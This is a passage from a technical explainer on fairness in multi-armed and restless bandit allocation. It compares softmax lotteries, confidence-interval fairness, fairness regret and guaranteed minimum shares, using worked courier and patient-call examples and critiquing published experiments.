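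Mellowmax also loses reward. *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (Gan, Zhang and Tan, 2020) proves that its long-run error is at most γ ln(n)/[ω(1−γ)], close to the logarithmic bound for softmax. But when one arm is clearly best, mellowmax does lose about ln(n)/ω, while the softmax loss shrinks exponentially. For the four patients, softmax at c = 5 loses 0.013 and mellowmax at ω = 5 loses 0.27. The paper's soft mellowmax operator reduces this loss by giving better actions more weight in the formula, but the convergence proof allows almost no extra weighting when values can run into the thousands.

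Pan and colleagues instead increase c at every update, for example by setting it to the square of the number of updates so far. The values then converge to Q*, but only because the lottery turns into a ranking. This defeats the lottery's purpose if it was meant to provide fairness.

A planner could instead keep c fixed and carry back the log-sum-exp, which is the expected value plus the entropy bonus. Pitis proves that this update is a contraction, and *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so in a more general setting. The resulting softmax lottery maximises long-run reward plus entropy/c, so by the earlier entropy argument its reward loss is again at most ln(n)/[c(1−γ)]. The planner would then have a single answer and a proven bound, but the values would no longer measure adherence alone. A patient's chance of a call could rise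 because calling her would make next week's chances more even, regardless of how much the call would help her or anyone else.

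## What changes when the values have to be learned?

When a planner has to learn the arms' values from results, an arm that does badly at first by chance gets a low estimate. The planner then selects it less often, so the error takes longer to correct. Several learning algorithms reduce this problem, but many of them still end up giving everything to the best arm.

### How bad luck lasts

Suppose a delivery platform gives each job to one of two couriers, Hema or Indira. Each delivers 60% of her jobs on time, but the platform doesn't know this. An on-time job scores 1 and a late one scores 0. After one trial job each, the platform assigns each later job by a softmax lottery based on their average scores so far.

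There is a 48% chance that one trial job is on time and the other late. If Hema's is late, her average is 0 and can't change until she gets another job. Indira gets most of the work, so her average soon settles near 0.6. From then on, Hema's chance of getting another job depends on c.

| c | Hema's chance of getting each job | Average wait for her next job |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 4 jobs |
| 5 | 4.7% | 21 jobs |
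| 10 | 0.25% | 404 jobs |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 163,000 jobs |

If the platform knew the true values, her chance would be 50% in every row. At c = 5, one on-time delivery would raise her average to 0.5 and her chance to 38%. But there is a 40% chance that her next job will be late too, and then she would have to wait again for another one.

Indira's first average of 1 was also wrong, but the platform soon corrected it because it kept giving her jobs. Underestimates last longer than overestimates because a worker with a low estimate stops getting the jobs that would correct it.

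Softmax satisfies every version of the order criterion when the values are known, but fails even the weakest version when they are estimated, because two equally good couriers will usually have different averages and therefore different chances of being chosen. The gap between their chances grows with c. If their averages differ by 0.1, their chances differ by 10 percentage points at c = 2 and by 76 points at c = 20.

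If c stays fixed, the loop eventually ends. With scores between 0 and 1, neither courier's chance can fall below 1/(1 + exp(c)), so both keep getting jobs and their averages both approach 0.6. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves a related result for lotteries based on predictions of each arm's value from the features of the situation. The chances converge if the temperature is high enough, even if the prediction formula is wrong.

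### Why one temperature schedule fails

If one courier is better, a lottery with a fixed c keeps sending some jobs to the other, so its regret against the best arm grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The usual remedy is to raise c as the data accumulate, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the timing is hard to get right.

Let Δ be the gap between the two arms' true values. Even if the platform knew both values exactly, c would have to grow about as fast as ln(tΔ²)/Δ, where t is the round, to keep regret on the order of ln(T)/Δ. For a gap of 0.1, that is eventually close to 10 ln(t). But if c exceeds 2 ln(t) from the start, in some problems the platform can permanently stop choosing the better arm.

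Suppose Indira now scores exactly 0.5 on every job, while Hema still scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Hema is better by 0.1. The platform gives each of them a trial job and then sets c to 4 ln(t). If Hema's trial job is late, her chance of getting job t is

1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × 4 ln t)) = 1 / (1 + t²).

She has a 10% chance of the third job, 6% of the fourth and 4% of the fifth. These chances shrink so fast that she has a 68% chance of never getting another job, even over infinitely many jobs. Her trial job is late 40% of the time, so in 27% of cases the platform drops the better courier after a single job and loses 0.1 per job forever.

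Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues find a schedule that works. It holds c at 1 for an opening phase and then switches to ln(tΔ²)/Δ. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million jobs, the opening phase lasts about 120,000 jobs, during which the couriers have nearly equal chances. (The abstract's claim that any schedule that moves in only one direction must fail is too strong, because this one never decreases.) To use this schedule, the platform has to know the gap and the total number of jobs in advance. They conclude that ordinary softmax exploration is no more effective at reducing regret than ε-greedy.

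The underlying problem is that, with a single c, the platform trusts an average from one job as much as an average from a thousand. Their solution is to scale each arm's random noise in the Gumbel form of the lottery by C/√N, where N is the number of times the platform has selected that arm and C is a constant. With C = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.28 for a courier with one job and 0.13 for a courier with 100. Hema's average of 0 would then not be a great obstacle, and her noise would stay large for as long as the platform passed her over.

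With K arms, the regret of this method grows at most in proportion to K(ln T)²/Δ, without any advance knowledge of Δ or T. The best-known methods achieve ln T instead of its square. The user needs to know roughly how variable the rewards are, because the guarantee worsens exponentially if C is much too small. The odds between two arms are also harder to explain, because the chances no longer have a simple formula. The method protects Hema from one bad day but doesn't prevent starvation, because the noise shrinks for every arm as the data accumulate and the best courier eventually gets nearly all the work.

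### Softmax without estimates

*Softmax policy gradient* is a learning method that doesn't estimate values at all. It keeps a preference score θ for each arm and selects arms with probability proportional to exp(θ). If the selected arm has chance p and earns reward Y, its preference rises by

step size × (1 − p) × Y,

and every other arm's preference falls by the step size times its own chance times Y.

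Suppose Hema and Indira start with equal preferences and the step size is 0.5. If Hema gets the first job and delivers on time, her preference rises by 0.25 and Indira's falls by 0.25. Hema then has a 62% chance of the next job, and Indira's chance drops to 38% even though she hasn't had a job yet. A late delivery scores 0 and leaves both preferences unchanged. When rewards are never negative, an arm's preference can rise only when the platform selects it, so an early lead tends to grow.

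Even so, *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the method eventually settles on the best arm with any constant step size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to arms described by shared features, if those features meet certain conditions. But settling on the best arm can take a very long time. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), the bound on the loss in round t is a constant divided by t, and the constant depends on the lowest chance the best arm ever has of being chosen. If bad luck typically pushes that chance down to 1 in 100, the bound grows by a factor of 10,000.

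Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, explains how the early commitment happens. When one arm is best, another is almost as good, and many are far worse, the bad arms quickly lose their share and the two good ones compete for it. Unless the step size is very small, one of the two, effectively chosen at random, has nearly all the probability by the time the bad arms are negligible. If it is the second-best arm, recovery can take longer than the whole programme.

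With two arms, a step size just below the gap Δ is enough to prevent this. With more arms, the step size may have to be as small as Δ², which for a gap of 0.1 means 0.01 instead of just under 0.1. Lattimore's proof treats time as continuous. Lattimore believes this approximation is accurate but hasn't proved it.

A follow-up, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), gives a guarantee for ordinary rounds. For ten arms, gaps between 0.1 and 1, and a million rounds, it requires a step size of about five millionths. Without its unstated constant, the regret bound is then about 60 million, but no rule could lose more than a million. The follow-up also reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small error in the proof of the 1/t result, and that the corrected regret bound is probably slightly weaker.

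When two arms are almost equally good, chance can decide which one wins. This is the main concern for a planner who cares about fairness, because it has little effect on regret and so is easy to miss when regret is the measure.

### Equal treatment until the evidence is in

Joseph and colleagues want their order rule to hold during learning as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must follow the rule in every round. It keeps a confidence interval for each arm, a range that very probably contains the arm's true value. If two arms' intervals overlap, the algorithm must give them equal chances of being chosen.

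Overlapping intervals also form chains. Suppose the interval for Hema is 0.60 to 0.80, for Indira 0.50 to 0.65, and for a third courier, Jaya, 0.40 to 0.55. The platform can be confident that Hema is better than Jaya, but it can't yet tell whether Indira is better or worse than either. Indira's chance of being picked therefore has to equal both Hema's and Jaya's, so each courier gets a third of the jobs. The algorithm picks at random among the arms chained to the one with the highest upper limit, and it permanently drops any arm that falls out of the chain.

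This caution increases regret. With k arms, the regret is at most of order √(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)), whereas methods without the fairness rule achieve about √(kT). The bound is uninformative until T is well above k³. For 100 arms, k³ is a million rounds, while the corresponding threshold for an ordinary method is about 100.

No fair algorithm can do much better. Joseph and colleagues prove this with a sequence of arms in which neighbours have either equal values or values that differ by a multiple of 1/(3k). Detecting such small differences takes about k² observations per arm. Until then every arm must have the same chance of being chosen, so each gets only one round in k, and the total is about k³ rounds. This slowdown in learning is surprising because the order rule never forbids choosing the best arm, so it loses no reward once the values are known.

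Fairness can cause much larger losses when the planner judges people by their features. If applicants repay a loan only when they meet every yes-or-no condition on an unknown list, any fair algorithm may lose a constant amount per round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features. The losses are much smaller if repayment depends on a simple weighted sum of the features. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) also uses chains for problems of this kind. Its bound adds up the interval widths of everyone in the chain, although the algorithm gets feedback only on the person it selects.

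Near-equal arms benefit from this rule for a long time. If Hema's true rate is 0.61 and Indira's is 0.60, the platform needs about 650,000 jobs from each of them to separate their intervals at δ = 0.05, after which it permanently stops assigning jobs to Indira.

Zhang and Wang apply the order rule to arms that suit different situations, such as creators whose videos appeal to different viewers. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the rule must hold for every possible viewer in every round. If rewards depend linearly on the viewer's features, their algorithm's regret grows as (ln T)², compared with ln T without fairness. They prove that no fair algorithm can improve on that rate.

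The extra factor comes from near-ties. After t rounds, a fair algorithm can't distinguish two creators whose values for a viewer differ by less than about √(ln(T)/t). The share of viewers with a gap this small and the loss on each of them are both roughly proportional to that threshold, so the expected loss in round t is about ln(T)/t. Adding that up over T rounds gives (ln T)². An ordinary algorithm can favour whichever creator looks better without waiting until it is nearly certain.

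False feedback can undermine this approach, because the algorithm can treat arms unequally based on false evidence. Zhang and Wang show that an attacker can make the fair algorithm's regret grow in proportion to T by faking an amount of reward that grows only with powers of ln T. Their robust version starts with a longer period of random selection and requires larger differences before it treats arms unequally. If the total fake reward is at most C, its regret grows as (ln T)² + C, which is again the best possible rate. In a simulation with ten arms, 10,000 rounds and C = 200, it made far fewer unfair decisions than the non-robust versions.

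The platform has to know C in advance, which is difficult when sellers or creators are secretly manipulating the feedback. The theorem for linear rewards also assumes that each arm is clearly the best choice for some share of the viewers. It therefore doesn't cover a creator who is second best for everyone, even though that arm is the most at risk of starvation.

### Learning the lottery itself

A planner who wants a softmax lottery for its own sake has no reason to raise c. The aim is then to learn the chances that softmax would give if the values were known. Wang and colleagues measure success at this with *fairness regret*. If pᵢ* is arm i's fair chance and pᵢ its actual chance, each round adds

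|p₁* − p₁| + … + |pₙ* − pₙ|.

In the first example, Hema's fair chance of being selected was 50%, but after one late delivery her actual chance was 4.7% at c = 5. Each round in that position adds 0.91 to the fairness regret.

They define *reward regret* as the shortfall in reward relative to the fair lottery, not the best arm. It can be negative, because an unfair rule can earn more than a fair one. In their experiments, one algorithm earned particularly high rewards partly because it was less fair than the others.

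That algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each arm's value. In each round, it finds the values within those intervals that would give the fair lottery the highest expected reward, and runs the lottery on them. This optimisation is difficult, so Wang and colleagues also offer a simpler method based on Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible value for each arm from the current posterior distribution and runs the lottery on the drawn values. The simplest version uses each arm's average reward so far, with an occasional random pick. With an exponential merit function, this is ordinary softmax exploration with a fixed c plus a little extra randomness. It did surprisingly well, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the lottery itself provides most of the exploration needed.

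For the methods based on intervals and on Thompson sampling, reward regret grows at most as √(KT) and fairness regret at most as (L/γ)√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. L is the steepest slope of the merit function, and γ is the lowest merit any arm can have. The bound on average unfairness per round therefore falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This guarantee is weaker than the one Joseph and colleagues give, because it limits only the total unfairness over the whole run, and much of that total could fall on one unlucky arm early on.

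If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, a softmax lottery has L/γ = c × exp(c). This ratio is about 15 at c = 2 and 220,000 at c = 10, so the guarantee is of little use for steep lotteries. The guarantee is probably too pessimistic, because it combines the steepest slope with the lowest merit, which occur at opposite ends of the range. By Nair's result, the effect of an error on any arm's chance of being chosen grows at most in proportion to c, not exponentially.

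Some such condition is unavoidable, though. Wang and colleagues prove that if the merit function can be steep enough, or the lowest merit small enough, every algorithm will have fairness regret proportional to T on some problem. A difference in value too small to detect could then greatly change an arm's fair share.

### Learning about patients who change

In *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, Sood, Jain and Gujar extend this approach to restless bandits with unknown transition probabilities. They measure a patient's merit as the long-run fraction of time she would adhere if called every week, minus the fraction if never called. Asha's merit is 0.83 − 0.40 = 0.43, Bina's is 0.20, and Chitra's is 0.56.

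Merit in this sense doesn't depend on a patient's current state, so Chitra doesn't lose priority when she lapses. With a merit function of exp(2x) and one call a week, she has a 44% chance of getting the call every week, Asha has 34% and Bina 22%.

However, the measure assumes that a patient gets either every call or none, while a lottery gives her calls in only some weeks. Chitra needs steady support, so with a call in 44% of weeks she would adhere only 12 percentage points more often than with no calls. Asha would gain 17 points from a call in 34% of weeks. The lottery favours Chitra based on what she would gain from a call every week, even though she would gain less than Asha from the calls it actually gives them.

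The learning algorithm divides the programme into episodes and keeps each patient's chance of being selected fixed within an episode. It counts how patients move between states, puts a confidence interval around each transition probability, and calculates merit from the optimistic ends of the intervals. The planner sees every patient's state each week, so it learns what happens without a call from the patients who don't get one, but it can learn the effect of calls only from patients who are selected.

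With one call per week, fairness regret grows at most as √(T ln T) over T episodes. The proof requires that no transition is certain and that the intervals eventually become narrow enough, which happened within 40 episodes in the simulations. A larger budget can make it harder to learn what happens without a call, since a planner who could call everyone would have to withhold some calls to find out. The researchers give no bound on reward regret. They argue that it has little meaning here because merit isn't the reward the planner collects, but a health programme would still want to know how many weeks of adherence it loses by using the lottery.

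### When only the group's result is visible

Sharma and colleagues have to learn their Shapley-based measure of merit from group totals alone. Suppose two workers would each score 0.5 alone but only 0.6 together. Whoever joins first contributes 0.5 and whoever joins second adds 0.1, so each worker's merit, averaged over both orders, is 0.3.

To estimate these contributions, their algorithm draws a group of K arms, where K is the budget, and puts them in random order. It tries the first arm alone, the first two together, and so on up to the full group. Each arm is credited with the change in the total when it joins. Arms with high estimated merit appear in more groups, which would distort the averages, so the algorithm gives less weight to results from groups it was likely to draw. It also mixes in some completely random groups so no group becomes too rare to learn from.

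Fairness regret then grows as T to the power 2/3, and Sharma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret over a million rounds is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 if it grew as √T. Learning is slower because the most informative groups aren't necessarily the ones a fair rule would choose, so the planner has to depart from that rule for a while to learn what it requires.

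The method also leaves much of the budget unused. A health worker who can make ten calls a week would make one in the first week of a cycle and two in the second, adding one each week and reaching ten only in the last, for an average of 5.5 calls a week. The fairness regret in this paper scales each smaller group up to full size, so it doesn't count the unused calls as a loss.

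## How do guaranteed minimum shares compare with softmax?

A *minimum share* guarantees every arm at least a stated share of the selections. Softmax also guarantees every arm some share, but usually a very small one, and a planner can raise it only by making all the selection probabilities more equal. Several algorithms impose a minimum directly and can guarantee the same share with a much smaller loss of reward. However, someone has to choose the minimum, and some published experiments set minimums higher than their budgets allow.

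### How much softmax guarantees

Suppose the arms' values differ by at most D. An arm's chance is lowest when its value is D below that of every other arm. With one selection per round, its chance is then

1 / [1 + (n − 1) × exp(cD)],

and in every other case it is higher. A planner who wants to promise each arm a chance of at least ℓ can therefore set c no higher than

ln[(1 − ℓ) / (ℓ(n − 1))] / D.

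With 100 patients, D = 1 and ℓ = 0.002, c can be at most 1.62. This guaranteed minimum is modest, at a fifth of an equal share. With one call a week, a patient at the minimum would wait almost ten years on average. With ten calls a week, drawn one name at a time, each patient's chance of a call in a given week is at least 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%.

The guarantee shrinks exponentially as D grows. With 100 patients and c = 2, it is 0.0014 for D = 1 but only 0.0000005 for D = 5. At one call a week, a patient selected with the latter probability would wait about 40,000 years on average. If the planner knows only that a call is worth between 0 and 20 weeks of adherence, the full range for γ = 0.95, the guarantee is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

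Setting c low enough to guarantee every patient a useful minimum chance of a call makes softmax less likely to choose the patients who would benefit most. Suppose a call is worth 1 for one patient and nothing for the other 99. At c = 1.62, the patient who would benefit gets the call only 4.8% of the time. If the planner instead reserved a 0.2% chance for each of the others and gave her the rest, she would get it 80.2% of the time. Softmax gives each of the other patients almost a 1% chance, about five times the guaranteed minimum, because c has to be low enough to maintain the guarantee for the worst possible set of values.

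### Shares in the long run

The simplest way to impose a minimum is to record how far behind each arm is. Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, do this for problems such as assigning tasks to crowdworkers, where some arms are unavailable in some rounds. Each arm i has a promised long-run share rᵢ. Its debt rises by rᵢ every round, falls by 1 when the algorithm selects it, and never drops below zero. The algorithm selects the available arms with the highest

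debt + η × estimated value.

The planner chooses the weight η, and the estimates are deliberately optimistic for arms with little data.

Suppose a platform promises Hema and Indira at least 20% of the jobs each, and already knows that Hema delivers 80% on time and Indira 50%. With η = 10, Indira needs three points of debt to offset Hema's lead of 0.3. Her debt grows by 0.2 per job, so she waits about 15 jobs and then gets roughly every fifth one. With η = 1,000, she waits about 1,500 jobs. The platform never makes up for that first wait, but her share still approaches 20% over time.

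Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually meets any set of minimum shares that lies strictly within what is achievable. Its average reward per round falls short of that of the best rule that knows the arms' values and meets the same minimum shares by at most n/(2η), plus a learning term that shrinks roughly as √(ln T/T). A larger η therefore reduces the loss but leaves neglected arms unselected for longer.

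In the main simulation, three arms had average rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 and promised shares of 50%, 60% and 40% respectively, with up to two selections per round. An algorithm without debts selected the weakest arm in only 40% of rounds, below its promised 50%. With debts, every arm had its promised share after 20,000 rounds, but at η = 1,000 the weakest arm was still below its share after 10,000. Keeping the promises would reduce the reward by only about 1% for a planner who knew the average rewards, because the 0.4 arm would replace the 0.5 arm in just one round in ten.

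Wang, Xiong and Li (2024), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, promise long-run shares in restless bandits whose transition probabilities the planner has to learn. At the start of each episode, their algorithm, Fair-UCRL, puts a confidence interval around every transition probability and solves a linear program. The solution gives how often to select each arm in each of its states, assuming the most favourable probabilities within the intervals. The program includes the promised shares as constraints, but enforces the budget only on average. To stay within the budget in every round, the algorithm ranks the arms by how often the solution would select them in their current states and selects the top k, the number the budget allows.

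With high probability, both the lost reward and each arm's shortfall in selections after T rounds grow no faster than about √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But these bounds guarantee little in a short programme. For 100 two-state arms with a promised share of 10%, the bound on an arm's shortfall exceeds the number of selections promised to it until at least round 40,000, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

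In a simulation with 300 arms and 100 selections per round, Fair-UCRL lost less reward than SoftFair. Although SoftFair has no quotas, its arms also eventually reached the guaranteed minimum shares. The simulation doesn't settle which approach is better, because a softmax rule's reward and its smallest shares both depend on c. The researchers also tested a stricter version of Fair-UCRL that makes all the guaranteed selections at the start of each episode. Those selections would take up 96 of every 160 rounds in this simulation.

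### Minimums that hold throughout

An arm can go unselected for long periods and still receive its long-run share. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) instead requires that, after every round t, each arm has been selected at least rᵢ × t times, rounded down, where rᵢ is the arm's promised share. An arm promised 5% must be selected at least once by round 20, twice by round 40, and so on.

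Their method works with any learning algorithm. An arm's shortfall is rᵢ × t minus its selections so far. If any arm's shortfall has reached a tolerance α, the method selects the arm with the largest shortfall. Otherwise, the learning algorithm chooses. With α = 0, every arm's shortfall always stays below one selection.

The proof requires every rᵢ to be below 1/n, so a shortfall grows by less than 1/n per round. It divides the range from α to α + 1 into n bands of equal width. An arm can climb at most one band per round, and each round the method takes an arm out of the highest occupied band. By induction, the top j bands never hold more than j arms. The method therefore pulls every arm before its shortfall reaches α + 1, and this guarantee holds ex post, meaning in every run rather than only on average.

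With UCB1, which picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, the extra loss compared with the best rule that guarantees the same minimum shares eventually stops growing. This happens because the forced selections provide so much data on the weaker arms that UCB1 hardly needs to explore them.

The guarantees themselves still reduce the reward in every round. If the arms' average rewards don't change, the loss per round can be calculated by multiplying each weaker arm's guaranteed share by its gap from the best arm, then adding the results. In one simulation by Patil and colleagues, the best of ten arms had an average reward of 0.8, the others averaged 0.02 to 0.10 less, and each had a guaranteed share of 5%. The nine weaker arms had to get 45% of the selections, but this reduced the reward by only 0.027 per round, or about 3%. In another simulation, the arms averaged 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4,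 the weaker two had guaranteed shares of 30% and 25%, and the loss was 19%.

*Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) guarantees each arm of a restless bandit a minimum number of selections in every window of L rounds. In the health programme, this might mean at least two calls to each patient in any 50 weeks. The worker follows the Whittle ranking until a patient is about to miss her minimum, and then calls her instead of the lowest-ranked patient on that week's list.

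They prove that waiting until the last moment is optimal if the transition probabilities meet certain restrictive conditions. With γ = 0.8, neither Asha's nor Bina's probabilities meet them, and Chitra's do only while her chance of adhering is below its long-run level. The proof also covers only one patient at a time. If 50 neglected patients reach their deadlines in the same week, a worker with ten calls can't reach them all, and the algorithm as written has no step for starting earlier.

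Simulations by Herlihy and colleagues suggest that the timing of forced selections affects the total benefit. They tested rules that guaranteed one selection in every 18-round window and otherwise followed a Whittle ranking. Making the forced selections at the end of each window achieved 87.4% of the benefit of the unconstrained ranking, while making them at random times achieved 90.8%.

### A minimum chance in every round

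The planner can also set a minimum on each arm's chance of selection. *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2019) requires this chance to be at least v in every round, averaged over the situations, or *contexts*, that might arise. Because only the average has to meet the minimum, a worker who is good at one kind of task can get most of those tasks and few of the others.

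Their algorithm picks the chances that best balance low estimated losses and high entropy while respecting the minimum. With one context and no minimum, it is the same as Exp3, a standard algorithm that runs a softmax lottery on the arms' estimated total losses. Their algorithm makes no assumption about how the losses arise, so the losses may even change in response to its choices. Its regret against the best fixed lottery with the same minimum grows as √T, the same rate as without a minimum.

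Chen and colleagues tested two arms that succeeded 40% and 20% of the time. Over 2,000 rounds, a guaranteed minimum share of v lowered the overall success rate by about 0.11 × v, so raising v from 0 to 0.45 lowered it from 37% to 32%. For a planner who already knew the arms' success rates, the drop would be 0.20 × v. The measured drop is smaller because a learning algorithm tries the weaker arm fairly often even without a guaranteed minimum.

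A minimum doesn't lower performance if each arm is the best choice often enough. In another test, each arm was better in one of two equally common contexts, and the minimum had no effect on performance. Even when one arm is better in both, the planner can reduce the loss by using the weaker arm in the context where the gap is smaller. Suppose the weaker arm's success rate is 60 percentage points lower in one context and 20 lower in the other. With v = 0.45, ignoring the contexts reduces the overall success rate by 18 points, while using the weaker arm only in the second context reduces it by 9. The weaker worker would then get her whole share from one kind of task, which she might not consider fair.

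### How ProbFair chooses the chances

Herlihy and colleagues apply a minimum chance to restless bandits with known transition probabilities. Their algorithm, ProbFair, gives each patient a fixed chance pᵢ of a call every week, whatever her state. Each chance must be between a minimum ℓ and a maximum u, and the chances must add up to k.

Fixing the chances makes each patient's long-run adherence easy to calculate. If Asha gets a call with probability p each week, her chance of adhering next week is 0.2 + 0.3p when she has lapsed and 0.7 + 0.2p when she is adhering. Let x be the fraction of weeks in which she adheres in the long run. It must satisfy

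x = x(0.7 + 0.2p) + (1 − x)(0.2 + 0.3p),

so x = (0.2 + 0.3p)/(0.5 + 0.1p). Bina's fraction is 0.2 + 0.2p, and Chitra's is (0.05 + 0.05p)/(0.45 − 0.3p).

| Chance of a call each week | Asha | Bina | Chitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Asha has diminishing returns, because calls help her most after a lapse and frequent calls make lapses rarer. Chitra has increasing returns. Calls help her most while she is adhering, and frequent calls keep her in that state. Bina's returns are constant. Each patient's formula is a ratio of two straight lines, so its curve never switches between bending down (concave) and bending up (convex). ProbFair uses this fact to maximise the total of these fractions over all patients:

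1. Put the patients with diminishing or constant returns in one group and those with increasing returns in another.
2. Try many ways of splitting the k calls between the groups, in small steps.
3. In the first group, shift chance towards whoever would gain most from a little more of it, until no shift helps. Standard methods solve this quickly.
4. In the second group, give as many patients as possible the maximum u, give at most one a chance in between, and leave the rest at ℓ.
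5. Keep the split with the highest total.

Step 4 works because returns are increasing. If two patients in this group both had chances strictly between ℓ and u, the planner could raise the total by shifting a little chance from one to the other. The whole procedure achieves at least 1 − ε times the best total, in time at most proportional to kn/ε³.

Suppose Asha, Bina and Chitra compete for one call a week. Without a minimum, ProbFair would give Chitra every call, and on average 1.27 of the three patients would be adhering. With a minimum of ℓ = 0.1, the best choice is to give Asha a 0.8 chance of each call and the other two 0.1 each, which leaves an average of 1.11 adhering. Giving Chitra the 0.8 chance instead would leave 1.10. The minimum changes who gets most of the calls because Chitra does well only if she gets nearly all of them. It also reduces the calls' total benefit by 28%, although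 it reserves only 20% of the calls for patients other than the one called most.

The published version of step 4 can assign u to the wrong patients. It first gives u to those who gain most from going from ℓ to u, then picks the patient whose share falls in between. Kavita, another invented patient, has returns that increase only slightly. If she has lapsed, her chance of adhering next week is 0.1 without a call and 0.4 with one. If she is adhering, the chances are 0.6 and 0.91. When she and Chitra share 1.5 calls a week, with ℓ = 0.1 and u = 1, the procedure calls Kavita every week and Chitra half the weeks, for a total of 1.07. Swapping them raises the total to 1.17. Trying each patient in turn as the one in between would fix this, though the error is probably small with 100 patients.

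Step 4 can also treat identical patients unequally, and fixing the sorting would not change this. If two patients identical to Chitra shared 1.1 calls a week, one would have a probability of 1 of being called and the other 0.1. This maximises adherence, but it violates even the weakest form of merit fairness, which softmax satisfies.

Once ProbFair has set each patient's probability of being selected, it has to choose exactly k patients each week. It uses a method by Srinivasan that takes two patients with probabilities between 0 and 1 and shifts probability from one to the other, in a random direction, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. The method weights the two directions so that each patient's probability stays the same on average. It repeats this until k patients are at 1 and everyone else is at 0.

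### What ProbFair costs

The main experiment had 100 randomly generated arms, 20 selections per round and 180 rounds. The table compares ProbFair with the window rule that makes its forced selections at random times. Benefit is measured as in the SoftFair tests, and unevenness is how far the distribution of selections is from taking turns. Both are scaled so that the Whittle ranking scores 100.

| Rule | Minimum over 180 rounds | Benefit | Unevenness |
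|---|---|---|---|
| ProbFair, ℓ = 0.056 | 10 on average | 88.7 | 81.8 |
| Window of 18 rounds | 10 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| ProbFair, ℓ = 0.1 | 18 on average | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| Window of 10 rounds | 18 | 81.5 | 52.7 |
| Taking turns | 36 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Random selection | 36 on average | 50.0 | 10.1 |

At ℓ = 0.056, the minimum takes up 28% of the selections, and ProbFair loses 11 points of benefit. At ℓ = 0.1, it takes up half, and the loss is 19 points. Only a small part of these losses comes from ignoring the arms' states, since ProbFair without a minimum scored 97.4 in a separate test.

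The window rule does better on both measures, though nobody has proved that it is close to optimal. It also guarantees each patient a call in 18 weeks. Under ProbFair, a patient with the minimum weekly call probability of 0.056 has about a 35% chance of getting no call in that time, but only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting none over all 180 weeks.

ProbFair's benefit averaged 79.8 on simulated sleep apnoea patients. SoftFair's higher score on similar data isn't directly comparable, because that test had half as many selections per round.

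### Minimums that the budget cannot cover

Guaranteeing each of n arms a minimum chance ℓ of being chosen is possible only if n × ℓ is at most k, the number of arms chosen per round. With 200,000 mothers and 1,000 calls a week, the ARMMAN programme could guarantee each mother at most a 0.5% chance per week, and doing so would use every call. If an arm is sometimes unavailable, its minimum also can't exceed the share of rounds in which it is available.

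Li and Varakantham tested a guarantee that each of 100 arms would be selected at least twice in every 15 rounds, with ten selections per round. Meeting it would take 200 selections per window, but 15 rounds provide only 150, or 160 if the window includes both end points. They report that this strict setting noticeably reduced the reward, but no selection rule could have met the guarantee. Their feasibility condition is too lenient because it counts one selection fewer per arm than the guarantee requires. Another of their tests, with 20-round windows, is barely feasible because the guarantee takes up at least 95% of the selections.

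The sleep apnoea test of Fair-UCRL has a similar problem. It had 20 patients, five selections per round, and minimum shares set at random between 0.1 and 0.7. If each patient's minimum was drawn separately, the minimums would add up to about eight selections per round, so some patients must have fallen short, although Wang, Xiong and Li report that the two they picked at random got their shares.

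Under softmax, patients' chances of getting a call always add up to the budget, so a planner can add patients or cut calls without recalculating a quota, although everyone's chances will fall. With guaranteed minimum shares, the planner has to notice when the minimums add up to more than the budget and decide whose share to reduce.

People outside the programme can check a guaranteed minimum more easily than a softmax lottery. An auditor can confirm from the call records alone that everyone got at least two calls in 50 weeks. To check a softmax lottery, the auditor would need every patient's value in every week, and even a correctly run lottery might have given someone no calls. Both methods require someone to choose a number, either the minimum, which the reward formula can't determine, or the softmax parameter c. Most patients would find it much harder to say what c should be than whether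 the minimum should be two calls or three.

### Mixing softmax with equal chances

A planner can combine the two approaches by running a softmax lottery most of the time and an equal lottery otherwise. If the share of equal lotteries is ε, then with one selection per round arm i's chance is

(1 − ε) × its softmax chance + ε/n.

The mixture gives every arm at least an ε/n chance of being selected, whatever the arms' values and however high c is. It still satisfies every version of the order criterion. If D is the largest gap between the Q-values of actions in the same state, the expected loss per selection is at most (1 − ε) × ln(n)/c + εD. Dividing this by 1 − γ gives a bound on the long-run loss.

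In the earlier example, where one patient has a value of 1 and 99 have a value of 0, ε = 0.2 guarantees each patient at least a 0.002 chance of getting the call. With c = 10, the patient who would benefit gets the call 80% of the time, compared with 4.8% for plain softmax with the same guarantee.

The next table applies several rules to Devi, Esha, Farah and Gita. The fourth rule is a softmax lottery that raises any chance below 0.05 to 0.05 and divides the remaining probability among the other patients by softmax. The last rule gives everyone a 0.05 chance and adds the remainder to the best patient's chance.

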